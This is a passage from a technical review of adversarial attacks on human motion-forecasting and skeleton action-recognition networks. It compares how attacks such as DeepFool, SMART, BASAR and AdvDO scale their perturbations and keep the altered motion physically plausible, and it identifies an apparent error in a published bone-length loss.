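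The same epsilon allows perturbations of very different sizes under the two conventions. For joints that span 1,600 mm from toe to head, Medina and Loh's larger setting, 0.01, allows 16 mm per coordinate, about five times the 3.3 mm that 0.01 allows on average under Duan and colleagues' rule for Human3.6M. A joint shifted by 16 mm in all three coordinates moves about 28 mm. Medina and Loh's smaller setting, 0.001, allows 1.6 mm per coordinate.

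### MotionMixer and the shrinking budget

Scaling can also distort a comparison between models within one paper. MotionMixer, by Bouazizi and colleagues, works from displacements and adds those it predicts to the latest pose to recover positions. At 25 frames a second, a joint that moves up and down at half a metre a second has vertical displacements between −20 and +20 mm, a range of 40 mm. The positions of a standing body range over 1,600 mm. One per cent of the range is therefore 0.4 mm for the displacements and 16 mm for the positions.

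Medina and Loh's results on Human3.6M show the gap that this calculation predicts. Medina and Loh report the average distance between the clean and attacked inputs without a unit, though the values are consistent with millimetres. In the table, the scaled attack is the iterated fast gradient sign method with an epsilon of 0.01, and the percentages are increases in average forecast error.

| Model | Input change, scaled attack | Rise in error | Input change, DeepFool | Rise in error |
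|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionMixer | 0.2 | 18% | 2.6 | 43% |
| PGBIG | 2.3 | 131% | 0.9 | 15% |
| STS-GCN | 13.1 | 220% | 2.6 | 20% |
| siMLPe, HRI, MMA | 10.7–11.7 | 284–316% | 0.7–0.9 | 22–29% |

The scaled attack changed MotionMixer's input by about a fiftieth as much as siMLPe's. This difference could help explain why MotionMixer looks by far the most robust under that attack, a result Medina and Loh credit to its use of displacements. The real gap in perturbation size is somewhat narrower, because small changes in displacement add up when converted back to positions. If all nine displacements in a ten-frame record shift by 0.2 mm in the same direction, the last position is off by 1.8 mm, which is still only about a sixth of siMLPe's average change.

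A closer match in size is PGBIG at the smaller epsilon of 0.001. Its input then changed by 0.3 and its error rose by 21.7 mm. MotionMixer's error rose by 12.9 mm for a change of 0.2. In proportion to the change, the two are about equally sensitive, so the scaled attack gives little reason to rank MotionMixer above PGBIG, let alone far above it. (Medina and Loh don't explain why PGBIG's own input changed so much less than that of the other position-based models.)

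### DeepFool, an attack without epsilon

The last two columns of the table come from an attack that needs no epsilon and so has nothing to scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, look for the smallest change that flips a classifier's label. In the simplest case the classifier computes one number, $f(x)$, and chooses the label by its sign. DeepFool approximates $f$ near the current input by a flat surface, for which the shortest way to zero is

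$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

Suppose $f(x) = 10$ and the gradient is (3, 4). The step is then −10/25 × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2 and brings the approximated value to zero. Because a real network is nonlinear, DeepFool repeats the calculation from each new point until the label changes, then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. The method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found smaller changes with it than with earlier attacks. They measure a classifier's robustness by the size of the change needed to fool it, and warn that an imprecise attack can lead to misleading conclusions about robustness.

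DeepFool has no natural stopping point when applied to a forecast, so Medina and Loh run it for ten iterations. Because the forecast and the input differ in length, they average the output gradients over time and pass the result back as the error of a single frame.

Under DeepFool, MotionMixer's error on Human3.6M rises the most, by 43%, compared with 15 to 29% for the other five models. This reversal undermines the first ranking but doesn't establish the opposite one, because DeepFool didn't change all inputs equally either. It changed MotionMixer's inputs by 2.6, about three times as much as those of four other models. Only STS-GCN's inputs changed by the same amount, and its error rose by 20%. One possible reason for these differences is that DeepFool's formula gives a longer step when the gradient is smaller, so the attack may change inputs most for the least sensitive models. For a classifier,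 needing a larger perturbation is a sign of robustness.

MotionMixer's poor result also doesn't recur on AMASS or 3DPW. DeepFool changed its input by about as much as before (2.6 and 2.5), but its error rose by only 1% on AMASS and not at all on 3DPW. siMLPe's error rose by 78% and 54% on the same datasets, even though DeepFool changed its input by half as much. This is the paper's best evidence that MotionMixer is hard to fool, and it doesn't depend on scaling.

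Even these figures are hard to compare because Medina and Loh measured the changes differently across models. In plots for AMASS and 3DPW, they use the average joint distance for STS-GCN but the mean Hausdorff distance for MotionMixer. The latter pairs each point with the nearest point in the other set, so it can never exceed the average distance between matching joints. For MotionMixer they also replace the last displacement with the last frame's positions, and the measured change there is zero, whereas attacks on other models concentrate in the last frame. If MotionMixer's last pose was also unperturbed during the attack itself, its forecasts started from the correct pose while the other models' forecasts did not.

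A fairer test would perturb the joint positions by the same amount for every model, then convert the result into each model's input format. Duan and colleagues' attack already works in this order. This approach would also properly test Medina and Loh's explanation, because taking differences between consecutive frames cancels a constant offset but doubles one that reverses at every frame.

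## An attack that penalises changes in bone length, velocity and acceleration

Duan and colleagues keep the L-infinity bound, with epsilon scaled to the skeleton's size, and add a penalty for unnatural changes in bone length, velocity and acceleration. The attack still searches for the perturbation that most worsens the forecast, but it now favours one that shakes the joints or stretches the bones only if the added forecast error outweighs the penalty.

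### The objective

In symbols, the attack looks for the altered sequence $X'$ that solves

$$\max_{X'}\; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f(X'), Y\big) - \lambda\, L_{\text{phys}}(X', X) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert X' - X\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon\, S(X)$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the distance between the forecast and the true future, averaged over all forecast frames and joints. $L_{\text{phys}}$ is the physical penalty, which combines a temporal loss and a bone-length loss. The number $\lambda$ (lambda) weights the penalty against the forecast error. Duan and colleagues set it to 0.5, so each unit of penalty cancels half a unit of forecast error. A change that adds 8 mm to the average forecast error and 10 to the penalty raises the objective by 8 − 5 = 3, so it is worth making. With only 4 mm of added error and the same penalty, the objective would fall by 1.

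### The temporal loss

The temporal loss adapts an idea from earlier attacks on action recognisers. It compares the first and second differences of the altered and original sequences, that is, their velocities and accelerations. Leaving aside how the sums are averaged, it has the form

$$L_{\text{temp}} = \sum_{n=1}^{2} \big\lVert \Delta^n X' - \Delta^n X \big\rVert$$

Differencing is linear, so the person's own movement cancels and $\Delta^n X' - \Delta^n X$ equals $\Delta^n\delta$, the differences of the perturbation. The table shows four perturbations of a single coordinate over five frames, none of which moves it by more than 3 mm. For simplicity, it sums absolute values.

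| Perturbation | Shifts in five frames (mm) | Velocity part | Acceleration part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady offset | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow drift | −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5, 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| One-frame twitch | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Shaking | 3, −3, 3, −3, 3 | 24 | 36 | 60 |

All four have the same L-infinity norm, yet the steady offset costs nothing and the shaking costs the most.

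Penalising changes from the original motion has an advantage over penalising all abrupt motion. When a heel strikes the floor, the foot decelerates sharply. A penalty on the altered sequence's own acceleration would reward the attack for softening that impact, which would look odd. The temporal loss instead penalises departures from the recorded deceleration.

A drawback is that the person's own movement cancels out of the penalty, so a given tremor is penalised equally on a sprinter's hand and on a hand resting on a table, where it is much easier to see.

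### The bone-length loss as printed

The formula that Duan and colleagues print for the bone-length loss compares total lengths. For one frame, with $\ell_b$ for the length of bone $b$, it amounts to

$$L_{\text{bone}} = \sum_b \ell_b(X) - \sum_b \ell_b(X')$$

There is no absolute value or norm around the difference, and this creates two problems.

One weakness of the bone-length loss is that it compares only total length, so changes in different bones can cancel. If the elbow of a straight arm slides 10 mm towards the shoulder, the upper arm becomes 10 mm shorter and the forearm 10 mm longer, but the total is the same and the loss is zero. Summing the absolute differences for each bone would give 20 mm. The norm bound doesn't prevent this change either. On an average Human3.6M sequence, an epsilon of 0.01 lets the elbow slide by up to 5.7 mm if the arm points along the diagonal between the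 axes, and an epsilon of about 0.018 allows the full 10 mm.

The other problem is the sign of the printed loss, which would make the penalty reward longer bones. If all 21 bones of a 22-joint skeleton grew by 5 mm, the loss would be −105. The attack subtracts half of the loss from its objective, so stretching the whole body would raise the objective by 52.5, before any averaging.

The published results suggest that the program behind them computes a different loss. When Duan and colleagues used the bone-length penalty alone, the mean absolute change per bone fell from 2.67 to 1.08 mm for LTD and from 2.60 to 0.35 mm for HRI, the attention model that detects repeated movements. A loss that rewarded longer bones would be very unlikely to reduce these changes.

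Taking the absolute value of the difference between the totals would not explain the results either. It would fix the sign but impose only one condition per frame on 21 bones. If the changes in the bones were unrelated, removing their common part would reduce their squared size by 1/21, and LTD's mean change would fall only from 2.67 to about 2.6 mm. Falls of 60% for LTD and 87% for HRI require a penalty on each bone. The printed formula is therefore probably a mistake, and anyone reimplementing the attack from the paper should compare the bones one by one.

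### The loop

The search is the usual projected gradient descent loop with a random start, but each step now follows the gradient of the whole objective, penalty included:

$$X' \leftarrow \text{Clip}_{X,\,\varepsilon S(X)}\Big\{X' + \alpha\, S(X)\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{X'}\,[\,L_{\text{pred}} - \lambda L_{\text{phys}}\,]\big)\Big\}$$

Duan and colleagues set epsilon between 0.01 and 0.05, with a step $\alpha$ of one tenth of epsilon, and run 50 rounds. At Human3.6M's average scale, this gives a bound of 3.3 to 16.5 mm per coordinate and a step of 0.33 to 1.65 mm.

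The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so the penalty can reverse a step but never make it smaller. Suppose raising the wrist by 1 mm in one frame would add 0.02 mm to the average forecast error and 0.03 to the penalty. The net gain is 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.005, so the wrist goes up by the full step of 0.33 mm. If the penalty rose by 0.05 instead, the net gain would be −0.005 and the wrist would go down by the same distance.

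When the two forces on a coordinate nearly balance, the coordinate can therefore keep moving back and forth across the balance point until the rounds run out. If a joint ends up one step out of line with its position in the next frame on all three axes, the mismatch is 0.57 mm. This shaking is small but not trivial, and shrinking the step over the 50 rounds would reduce it.

The random start makes the penalty harder to reduce, because the attack begins with a badly shaking skeleton. If the program draws each coordinate's shift uniformly from the range the bound allows, the starting perturbation already has a root-mean-square velocity change of about 4.7 mm per frame and an acceleration change of about 8.1 mm per frame squared. The attack has to smooth this motion while making the forecast worse. It has enough steps to do so, because 50 steps can move a coordinate across the whole permitted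 range two and a half times.

Each round ends by clipping every coordinate separately, which can undo some of the smoothing. If a joint drifts by 1 mm a frame and then stops at the limit, the stop adds 0.6 m/s² of acceleration in a single frame. Later rounds can reduce this spike, but no smoothing follows the final clip, so the finished sequence is guaranteed only to satisfy the norm bound.

### What the penalties change

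Duan and colleagues tested the effect of the penalties with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to measure what each contributes. They used Human3.6M and an epsilon of 0.01. The table gives the results for LTD, whose error at one second on clean input is 114.3 mm.

| LTD, epsilon 0.01 | No penalties | Both penalties | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in bone length (mm) | 2.67 | 1.00 | 63% |
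| Mean change in velocity (mm per frame) | 6.07 | 1.08 | 82% |
| Mean change in acceleration (mm per frame²) | 8.86 | 1.08 | 88% |
| Forecast error at 1000 ms (mm) | 267.7 | 210.5 | 21% |

At 25 frames a second, the velocity change falls from 152 to 27 mm/s and the acceleration change from 5.5 to about 0.7 m/s². The motion becomes much smoother, but the attack does less damage. It adds 153.4 mm to the clean error without penalties and 96.2 mm, or 63% as much, with both. Shaking and stretching therefore account for a good part of the plain attack's damage, but not most of it. The penalised attack still raises LTD's error at one second by 84%.

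Small differences between these figures mean little. In the test of the scale function, a setting that appears to be the same gave an error about 2 mm higher, which the random start could explain.

The numbers also give a rough picture of the perturbation that remains. Duan and colleagues put the mean shift of LTD's joints at about 3.2 mm, three times the mean change in velocity per frame. Most of the perturbation is thus a slowly varying offset, the kind that the temporal loss leaves nearly free. Some wobble remains on top of it, and the ratio of acceleration change to velocity change indicates how fast. For an oscillation that repeats every $P$ frames,

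$$\frac{\text{change in acceleration}}{\text{change in velocity}} = 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{P}\right)$$

A shift that reverses at every frame has a period of $P = 2$ frames and a ratio of 2. The plain attack's ratio is 8.86/6.07 ≈ 1.46, which corresponds to a period of 3.8 frames, or about 6.5 oscillations a second. The penalised attack's ratio of 1 corresponds to six frames, or about four oscillations a second. These are only typical values, because real perturbations mix many frequencies, but they are consistent with Duan and colleagues' remark that the perturbed motion looks like shaking when animated. The penalties make the tremor much smaller and somewhat slower but do not remove it.

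### Why the temporal penalty also protects bones

Each penalty also somewhat affects the quantity the other measures. Duan and colleagues found that the temporal loss reduces changes in bone length even without the bone-length loss.

A forearm lying along one axis shows how this can happen. To first order, its length changes by the difference between the shifts of its two ends along the bone. Suppose the most harmful direction for the wrist is forwards in one frame and backwards in the next, and the reverse for the elbow. The plain attack shifts both joints in these directions by the full 3.3 mm allowed, so the forearm is 6.6 mm too long in one frame and 6.6 mm too short in the next. The temporal loss penalises these reversals, so both joints end up close to their true positions and the forearm returns to nearly its proper length.

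This protection is a side effect and has a gap. If the most harmful direction is forwards for the wrist and backwards for the elbow in every frame, both joints can stay at their limits throughout. The forearm is then always 6.6 mm too long, but neither joint's velocity or acceleration has changed, so the temporal loss is zero. The result looks like a person with a slightly longer forearm. A program that only checks whether each bone's length stays constant during the recording would miss the error, but one that had this person's measurements would detect it.

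Only the bone-length loss closes that gap. For LTD, it accounts for most of the reduction, since the mean change is 1.08 mm with this penalty alone and 1.00 mm with both penalties.

The bone-length loss is less effective at preventing shaking. If all the joints jump from side to side together, every bone keeps its length, so an attack that used only this loss could still make the whole skeleton shake violently.

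### One lambda for every model

The effect of the bone-length penalty varies a good deal between models. With that penalty alone and the same epsilon, the mean change per bone was 1.08 mm for LTD, 0.42 mm for the convolutional TrajectoryCNN and 0.35 mm for HRI.

Part of the reason may be how Duan and colleagues add up the terms of the objective. They average the forecast error over frames and joints but don't treat all the penalty terms the same way. The models also take records of different lengths, 10 frames for LTD and TrajectoryCNN and 50 for HRI. Summing a penalty over frames gives each coordinate the same weight whatever the record's length, but averaging it gives each coordinate a fifth as much weight in a 50-frame record as in a 10-frame one, because each frame counts for a fiftieth of the total instead of a tenth. The same lambda can therefore make a penalty strict for one model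 and mild for another.

Record length can't explain the whole difference, because TrajectoryCNN has the same 10-frame input as LTD, yet the bones in its inputs changed less than half as much. The networks themselves must matter too. When a forecast is very sensitive to a joint's position, the forecast gradient is large and outweighs the penalty more often, so the attack makes more unnatural changes to the inputs of more sensitive models.

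This complicates comparisons between models. If one predictor's error rises more than another's under the penalised attack, some of the gap may arise because its inputs deviate further from natural motion. A fairer comparison would adjust lambda for each model until bone lengths, velocities and accelerations deviated by the same amounts across models before comparing errors.

The effect of a given lambda can also depend on the dataset's units. The scale function adapts the bound and the step to those units, but the balance between the terms stays the same only if each term contains the same power of length. If the forecast error were a distance and the temporal loss a squared distance, switching from millimetres to metres would divide the error by a thousand and the temporal loss by a million, and a lambda of 0.5 would have almost no effect.

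### Discouraged but not forbidden

Whatever its value, lambda only controls how strongly changes are penalised. The attack can still produce any bone length or acceleration if the gain in forecast error outweighs the penalty. A low mean can also hide a large violation. If one bone out of 21 changes by 5 mm and the other 20 by 0.8 mm each, the mean is still 1.00 mm, the same as the mean for LTD with both penalties.

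Raising epsilon gives the attack more room for such violations. At 0.05, the largest value that Duan and colleagues use, the bound alone would let a bone's length change by as much as 57 mm on an average Human3.6M sequence. They acknowledge that a large epsilon breaks the natural kinematics of the motion. The penalties were meant to keep the motion plausible where a norm bound could not, but they still depend on a small bound to do so.

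### Newton's second law without forces

The temporal loss depends on Duan and colleagues' assumption that forces in the body don't change abruptly. They also appeal to Newton's second law, but that law alone doesn't rule out any motion, because some force would produce any given acceleration. The attack doesn't compute forces or check whether muscles or the floor could supply them.

A predictor that does model forces shows how much this leaves out. Zhang, Kephart and Ji (2024), in *Incorporating Physics Principles for Precise Human Motion Prediction*, introduce PhysMoP, which is built on the Euler-Lagrange equations, a form of Newton's laws suited to jointed bodies:

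$$M_t\,\ddot{q}_t + C_t = G_t$$

Here $q_t$ describes the body in frame $t$ with 75 numbers: 72 angles for the joints and the body's overall rotation, and three coordinates for its location. The acceleration of these numbers is $\ddot{q}_t$. $M_t$ is a 75-by-75 matrix that depends on the pose and on how the body's mass is distributed. $C_t$ contains gravity and the forces that arise from rotation, and $G_t$ contains the forces from the muscles and the ground. Neural networks estimate $M_t$, $C_t$ and $G_t$ from the observed motion. PhysMoP then solves the equation for the acceleration, uses it to update the velocity, and uses the velocity to find the next pose.

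Errors accumulate as PhysMoP repeats this frame by frame, so Zhang and colleagues combine the result with a forecast from an ordinary network. But the physics helps a great deal over short periods, and at 80 milliseconds PhysMoP's error is at most a tenth that of traditional data-driven predictors.

The temporal loss has no counterpart to $M_t$. It penalises an acceleration change of 0.7 m/s² equally at the hand and at the hips, although giving a 0.4 kg hand that much extra acceleration takes about 0.3 newtons, while a 35 kg trunk needs about 25. A penalty based on force would let the hand tremble slightly and keep the trunk almost still.

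The penalties also leave out contact with the ground, which is hard to add because the standard data preparation removes the body's overall movement. A foot that stood still on the floor in the recording then slides backwards under the hips in the prepared data, and nothing shows where the floor is or which foot carries the weight. Zhang and colleagues keep translation and rotation in both training and testing, which they describe as a more challenging setting. An attack that penalised impossible ground forces would need data that keeps this movement.

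Neither penalty includes joint limits, although adding them would require only the range of motion of each joint. The attack can therefore bend a straight elbow slowly backwards and incur almost no penalty. Modelling forces wouldn't prevent this either, unless the model also limited the forces or angles at the elbow.

The penalties also share the limitation that they measure how far the altered sequence has moved from a single recording, not whether people ever move in the new way. Chang and colleagues, who study attacks on action recognisers, argue that optimising over only the given sample leads the result away from the distribution of natural motion and lowers its quality. They check this with measures that include the proportion of foot sliding, which can occur even when the perturbation is smooth and the bones stay rigid.

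## Other ways to keep a perturbed motion natural

Most other attacks designed to keep motion natural target action recognisers, and many stop as soon as the label changes. Adapting one to a motion predictor, which outputs no label, requires another stopping rule and sometimes another way to score the result. The attacks differ mainly in what they constrain. Some keep the altered motion close to the recording, and others keep the bones rigid or the joints within their limits. The most recent one keeps the result close to real motion in general.

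### Penalties without a norm bound

SMART, the attack by Wang and colleagues, penalises unnatural changes much as Duan and colleagues' attack does, but it has no epsilon. It minimises a weighted sum, with 40% of the weight on fooling the recogniser and 60% on a perceptual loss:

$$L_p = 0.7\,L_{\text{bone}} + 0.3\,\big(0.6\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + 0.4\,\lVert\Delta^2\delta\rVert_2^2\big)$$

The bone term squares the change in each bone's length in each frame, so a longer forearm cannot offset a shorter upper arm. The other two terms penalise shifts in position and changes in acceleration. Wang and colleagues tried derivatives up to the fourth. They left out velocity because penalising consecutive derivatives over-constrained the search. The fourth derivative added only small gains.

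Because the loss includes position, it also penalises a steady offset, which Duan and colleagues' temporal loss does not. If a single coordinate shifts by 3 mm over five frames, the terms in brackets come to 27 when the offset is steady and about 200 when it reverses at every frame. They also come to 27 for a 3 mm twitch in one frame.

Using SMART to attack a motion predictor would require replacing the classification loss with the forecast error. Only the penalty would then limit the size of the perturbation. Suppose the error grows in proportion to the shift, as $gs$, and the penalty with its square, as $cs^2$. The best shift for the attacker is $s = g/2c$, so a predictor that is twice as sensitive gets a perturbation twice as large, and its error rises four times as much. Comparing predictors this way would require adjusting the penalty weights until the shifts were equal.

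### Resetting the bones after each step

Liu and colleagues restore the bone lengths exactly. After each gradient step, their attack clips every joint to an L-infinity bound and then works outwards from the root joint. It keeps each bone's new direction, restores its original length, and moves the rest of the limb with the corrected joint.

This correction can break the norm bound. Suppose an upper arm points along the x-axis, with the forearm at right angles to it. Within a 3 mm bound, the attack shifts the shoulder by +3 mm, the elbow by −3 mm and the wrist by +3 mm, all along the x-axis. The upper arm is now 6 mm too short, so the correction moves the elbow to +3 mm and carries the wrist with it to +9 mm, three times the limit. The next round clips the wrist again, but no clip follows the last correction. Duan and colleagues' attack ends with a clip, so it stays within the bound but can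 change bone lengths.

Two penalties cover what the correction leaves out. One discourages acceleration in the altered motion itself, but Wang and colleagues warn that this dampens vigorous movements such as jumping. The other comes from a critic, a small network trained to distinguish altered skeletons from real ones while the attack is trained to fool it. The critic's input is the cosine of the angle between each pair of major bones, so it can learn which poses are plausible without a list of joint limits. However, it processes one frame at a time and cannot detect shaking. The cosine is also the same for an elbow bent ten degrees forwards or backwards, so the critic has to infer the direction from the angles to other bones.

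Liu and colleagues tested whether the attack could make ST-GCN, a graph network for action recognition, predict the label it had scored lowest. With an epsilon of 0.004, the attack succeeded on 78 to 89% of sequences from NTU RGB+D, a large set of depth-camera recordings. With 0.012, it succeeded on more than 99%. When it changed only one group of joints, it succeeded on 60 to 93% of sequences with an epsilon of 0.04.

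*Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) writes its bone-length constraints as equations that the solution must satisfy. Its solver, the alternating direction method of multipliers, penalizes each violated equation through a multiplier that it updates at each iteration. A fixed lambda, by contrast, only discourages violations.

The bone correction, the smoothness penalty and the critic do not use labels, so all three would work unchanged against a motion predictor. An attacker could replace the false label with a false future, such as a hand that stops short of the robot's path, and push the forecast towards it. Attacks on a few joints would be harder to hide. Against a recogniser, an attacker can alter the legs when the action depends on the arms, but a motion predictor has to forecast every joint.

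### Changing only the body's proportions

Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition*, take the opposite approach. Their attack leaves every bone's direction alone and changes only its length, by a factor that stays the same throughout the sequence. Starting from the root, it places each joint $j$ relative to its parent $i$:

$$s'_{t,j} = s'_{t,i} + \beta_{ij}\,(s_{t,j} - s_{t,i})$$

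The attack scales each bone's length by one factor $\beta_{ij}$, so it adjusts only 24 numbers for NTU RGB+D and 30 for HDM05, a motion-capture dataset. Projected gradient descent keeps each factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The result looks like the same movement by a person with slightly different proportions, with no jitter and no change in joint angles. However, the left and right sides need not match, and at the largest $\varepsilon$, 0.5, a forearm can become 50% longer.

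On HDM05, the attack fooled ST-GCN on more than 70% of sequences with an epsilon of 0.1 and more than 90% with 0.2. On NTU RGB+D, the success rates at the same epsilons were a little over 10% and 20%. Long bones near the base of the spine had the most effect. Tanaka and colleagues normally stop the attack at the first wrong label, when ST-GCN's average confidence in that label on HDM05 is about 50%. Running all 50 rounds raises that confidence to 75–83%.

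A 10% change in bone length is far outside the norm bounds used against motion predictors. If the thigh and shin are each 450 mm long, a 10% increase makes a straight leg 90 mm longer. The attack would be a useful test for predictors trained on Human3.6M, because its fixed-size skeleton has only one set of proportions. The true future would need to be rescaled by the same bone factors before scoring. Otherwise, even a perfect forecast for the altered body would put the foot 90 mm from its recorded position.

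### Perturbing joint angles

A third option is to perturb the joint angles and compute the coordinates from them (forward kinematics). Bones then stay rigid without a penalty or correction, and joint limits become simple lower and upper bounds on the angles.

Equal changes in angle move joints by very different distances. A turn of 0.01 radian (about 0.6 degrees) at the hip moves the foot, 0.9 m away, by 9 mm, while the same turn at the ankle moves the toes, 0.2 m away, by 2 mm. Turns also add up along a limb. If the knee, 0.45 m from the foot, also turns by 0.01 radian in the same direction, the foot of a straight leg moves 13.5 mm in total. A single epsilon for all angles therefore allows the largest movements at the hands and feet. Dividing each joint's limit by its distance from the end of the limb would give every joint the same maximum effect on the position of that end.

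An attack on joint angles still needs a penalty on abrupt changes, because a skeleton with rigid bones can shake. If the hip angle alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 radian at 25 frames a second, the foot's acceleration changes by about 22 m/s², more than twice the acceleration due to gravity.

*Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* (2024) uses joint rotations for a different kind of attack, which plants a trigger movement in a recogniser's training data. The attacker chooses a target position for one joint, and inverse kinematics finds rotations along the limb that bring the joint there. Forward kinematics then updates all the joints further out, each parent before its child.

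The same conversion would work for a motion predictor that takes coordinates as input. The attacker would convert the recording to angles, perturb them, and convert the result back. With white-box access, the chain rule turns the gradient for coordinates into one for angles,

$$\nabla_\theta L = K^{\top}\,\nabla_X L,$$

where the matrix $K$ shows how far each coordinate moves per unit of each angle. The hip's gradient adds up the effects on the knee, ankle and toes, so the attack would find coordinated movements of the whole leg.

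### Searching among natural motions

Diao and colleagues combine joint angles with a search that needs only the recogniser's labels, not its gradients. Their attack, BASAR, starts from a different motion that already has a wrong label and walks back towards the original, repeating three steps:

1. Move a short distance at random, at right angles to the direction of the original, with smaller changes to joints where they show most, such as those in the spine.
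2. Move towards the original as long as the label stays wrong.
3. Project the result onto natural poses by converting it to joint angles, enforcing the joint limits, keeping angular accelerations close to the original's, and converting back to coordinates.

BASAR's search starts from a motion with a wrong label and keeps that label throughout, so it succeeded on every sequence. A more informative measure is how often it ended with a natural motion, one in which every pose respects the bone lengths and joint limits. On HDM05, this share was 99.55% for ST-GCN and 60.52% for the recogniser SGN, but only 0.13% for MS-G3D. Without the projection, it was zero for all three.

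The share varies so much partly because the projection can restore the correct label. When this happens, BASAR returns to the unprojected motion and moves towards the projected one only as far as the label stays wrong, so the final motion can still break the constraints. Against MS-G3D, it nearly always did. Diao and colleagues also added the projection to Rays, an attack designed for images. Against SGN, the projection raised the share of natural motions on HDM05 from 60.8% to 94.0% and the success rate from 73.1% to 96.0%.

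Each step of such a search requires at least one query to the recogniser. *Bones of Contention* (2025) reduces the number of queries by focusing on key joints. Its attack, ISAAC-K, enforces bone lengths from joint to joint and corrects the direction of the perturbation between adjacent frames. It outperformed BASAR.

An attack on a motion predictor could replace the label with an error threshold, counting a perturbation as adversarial if the forecast error exceeded, say, 150 mm. *DTP-Attack* (2026) already attacks vehicle trajectory predictors using only yes-or-no decisions about the output. However, if the search began with a wave and compared the forecast with the future of a reach, the error would be large because the motions differ, not because the predictor failed. The meaningful result would be how close the search could get to the original motion before the error fell below the threshold.

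### Gradients that take account of movement

Lu, Wang and colleagues, in *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition*, change how the attack computes its direction instead of adding a constraint. An ordinary gradient treats each frame as independent, although a joint's position in one frame largely determines its position in the next. Lu and colleagues fit a simple model of this dependence to each sequence, $S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + B_t$ plus noise, and add the effect on the next frame to each frame's gradient:

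$$\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial S_{t-1}}\right)_{\text{new}} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial S_{t-1}} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial S_t}\,A_t$$

If the ordinary gradient for a wrist coordinate is +1 in one frame and −1.2 in the next, a sign-based attack moves the wrist in opposite directions. When $A_t$ is 1, the first frame's gradient becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the wrist moves in the same direction in both frames. A second version extends this to two frames ahead.

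Lu and colleagues assume an attacker with no access to the recogniser, its training data or any labels. They train an encoder on unlabelled motions to place similar ones close together, then push the altered motion away from the original and towards dissimilar ones. On NTU60, the 60-action version of NTU RGB+D, their strongest variant fooled six recognisers 12 to 39% of the time with an epsilon of 0.01.

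With two frames of look-ahead, the new gradient produced more natural motion than the ordinary iterative attack, cutting a combined measure of changes in position, bone length and acceleration from 95.9 to 65.6. The fooling rate also rose slightly for all six recognisers. The only fixed limit is still the L-infinity bound, so bones can stretch within it.

This gradient would be easy to use with a forecast error, but many predictors take ten frames as input, which gives the model of movement little data to fit. The ban on labels would matter less, because anyone with unlabelled recordings can train a substitute motion predictor, using the later frames of each recording as the correct answer.

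### Drivable paths for cars

Attacks on vehicle trajectory predictors are a closer match in one respect, because they also target a forecast. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) perturbs a car's acceleration and the curvature of its path instead of its positions. A standard motion model, the kinematic bicycle model, uses these two controls to compute each new position, heading and speed from the previous ones. The attack uses projected gradient descent to find harmful controls within a real car's limits, so any path it produces is drivable under that model.

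The recorded positions are half a second apart, which is too far to estimate acceleration reliably, so Cao and colleagues first reconstruct a denser path that fits both the recorded positions and the vehicle's limits. A penalty on distance from the original path keeps the altered path close to it.

AdvDO compares its attack with an earlier one that searches over positions and takes its limits from dataset statistics. Those limits were too loose, because the highest acceleration in the data was over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. Between 9 and 14% of the earlier attack's paths broke the curvature limit, compared with none of AdvDO's. The table gives average forecast errors for AgentFormer, a transformer-based predictor, when it also receives a map as input.

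| Attack on AgentFormer | Average error (m) | Paths that break the curvature limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 0% |
| Earlier search | 2.34 | 10% |
| Earlier search with real vehicle limits | 1.88 | 0% |
| AdvDO, first state fixed | 3.39 | 0% |
| AdvDO, latest state fixed | 2.23 | 0% |

Correcting the limits removed nine tenths of the earlier attack's effect, because that attack had depended on driving no car could do. AdvDO did far more damage within the same kind of limits, so a realistic attack can still be strong if it searches over the controls directly. Much of the damage came from changing the car's latest state, since holding that state fixed reduced the added error from 1.56 to 0.40 m.

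For a human body, the controls would be the forces or angular accelerations at each joint. Small changes in these add up to a smooth change in position. An extra 0.5 m/s² at the hand over a ten-frame record (0.36 seconds) moves the hand about 32 mm without making it shake, which is far outside a 3 mm bound. But the body is much harder to model than a car because it has dozens of controls, whose limits depend on the pose, the person's strength and contact with the ground.

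A perturbed path can be drivable and still show a different manoeuvre. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* therefore constrains the future as well as the past, so that the whole path stays consistent with the driver's original manoeuvre. Duan and colleagues' attack on motion predictors applies its penalties only to the observed frames, so a joint can be 5.7 mm out of place in the last observed frame and return to its recorded path one frame later. At 25 frames a second, that jump adds a velocity of about 14 cm/s.

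The attacks leave different things free to change:

| Attack | Holds exactly | Limits or penalises | Leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Nothing | Position, acceleration, bone length | Joint limits |
| Liu and colleagues | Bone lengths | Joint shifts, acceleration, implausible poses | Small turns of the bones |
| Tanaka and colleagues | Bone directions, timing | Bone lengths | Differences between left and right |
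| BASAR | Bone lengths and joint limits, if the projection survives | Distance, acceleration | Coordinated changes in angle |
| Lu and colleagues | L-infinity bound | Nothing | Bone lengths and joint limits within the bound |
| AdvDO | Limits on acceleration and curvature | Distance from the original path, collisions | Manoeuvres near the original |

### Closeness to real motion in general

Most of these designs use a single recording as the standard for natural motion. Chang and colleagues instead use the distribution of real motion, as learned by a diffusion model. To train such a model, researchers add random noise to recorded motions and train a network to remove it. To do this, the network must learn what real motions look like, and its corrections point towards regions where real motions are common. An attack can use these corrections to distinguish small changes that lead to other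 plausible movements from those that lead to jitter.

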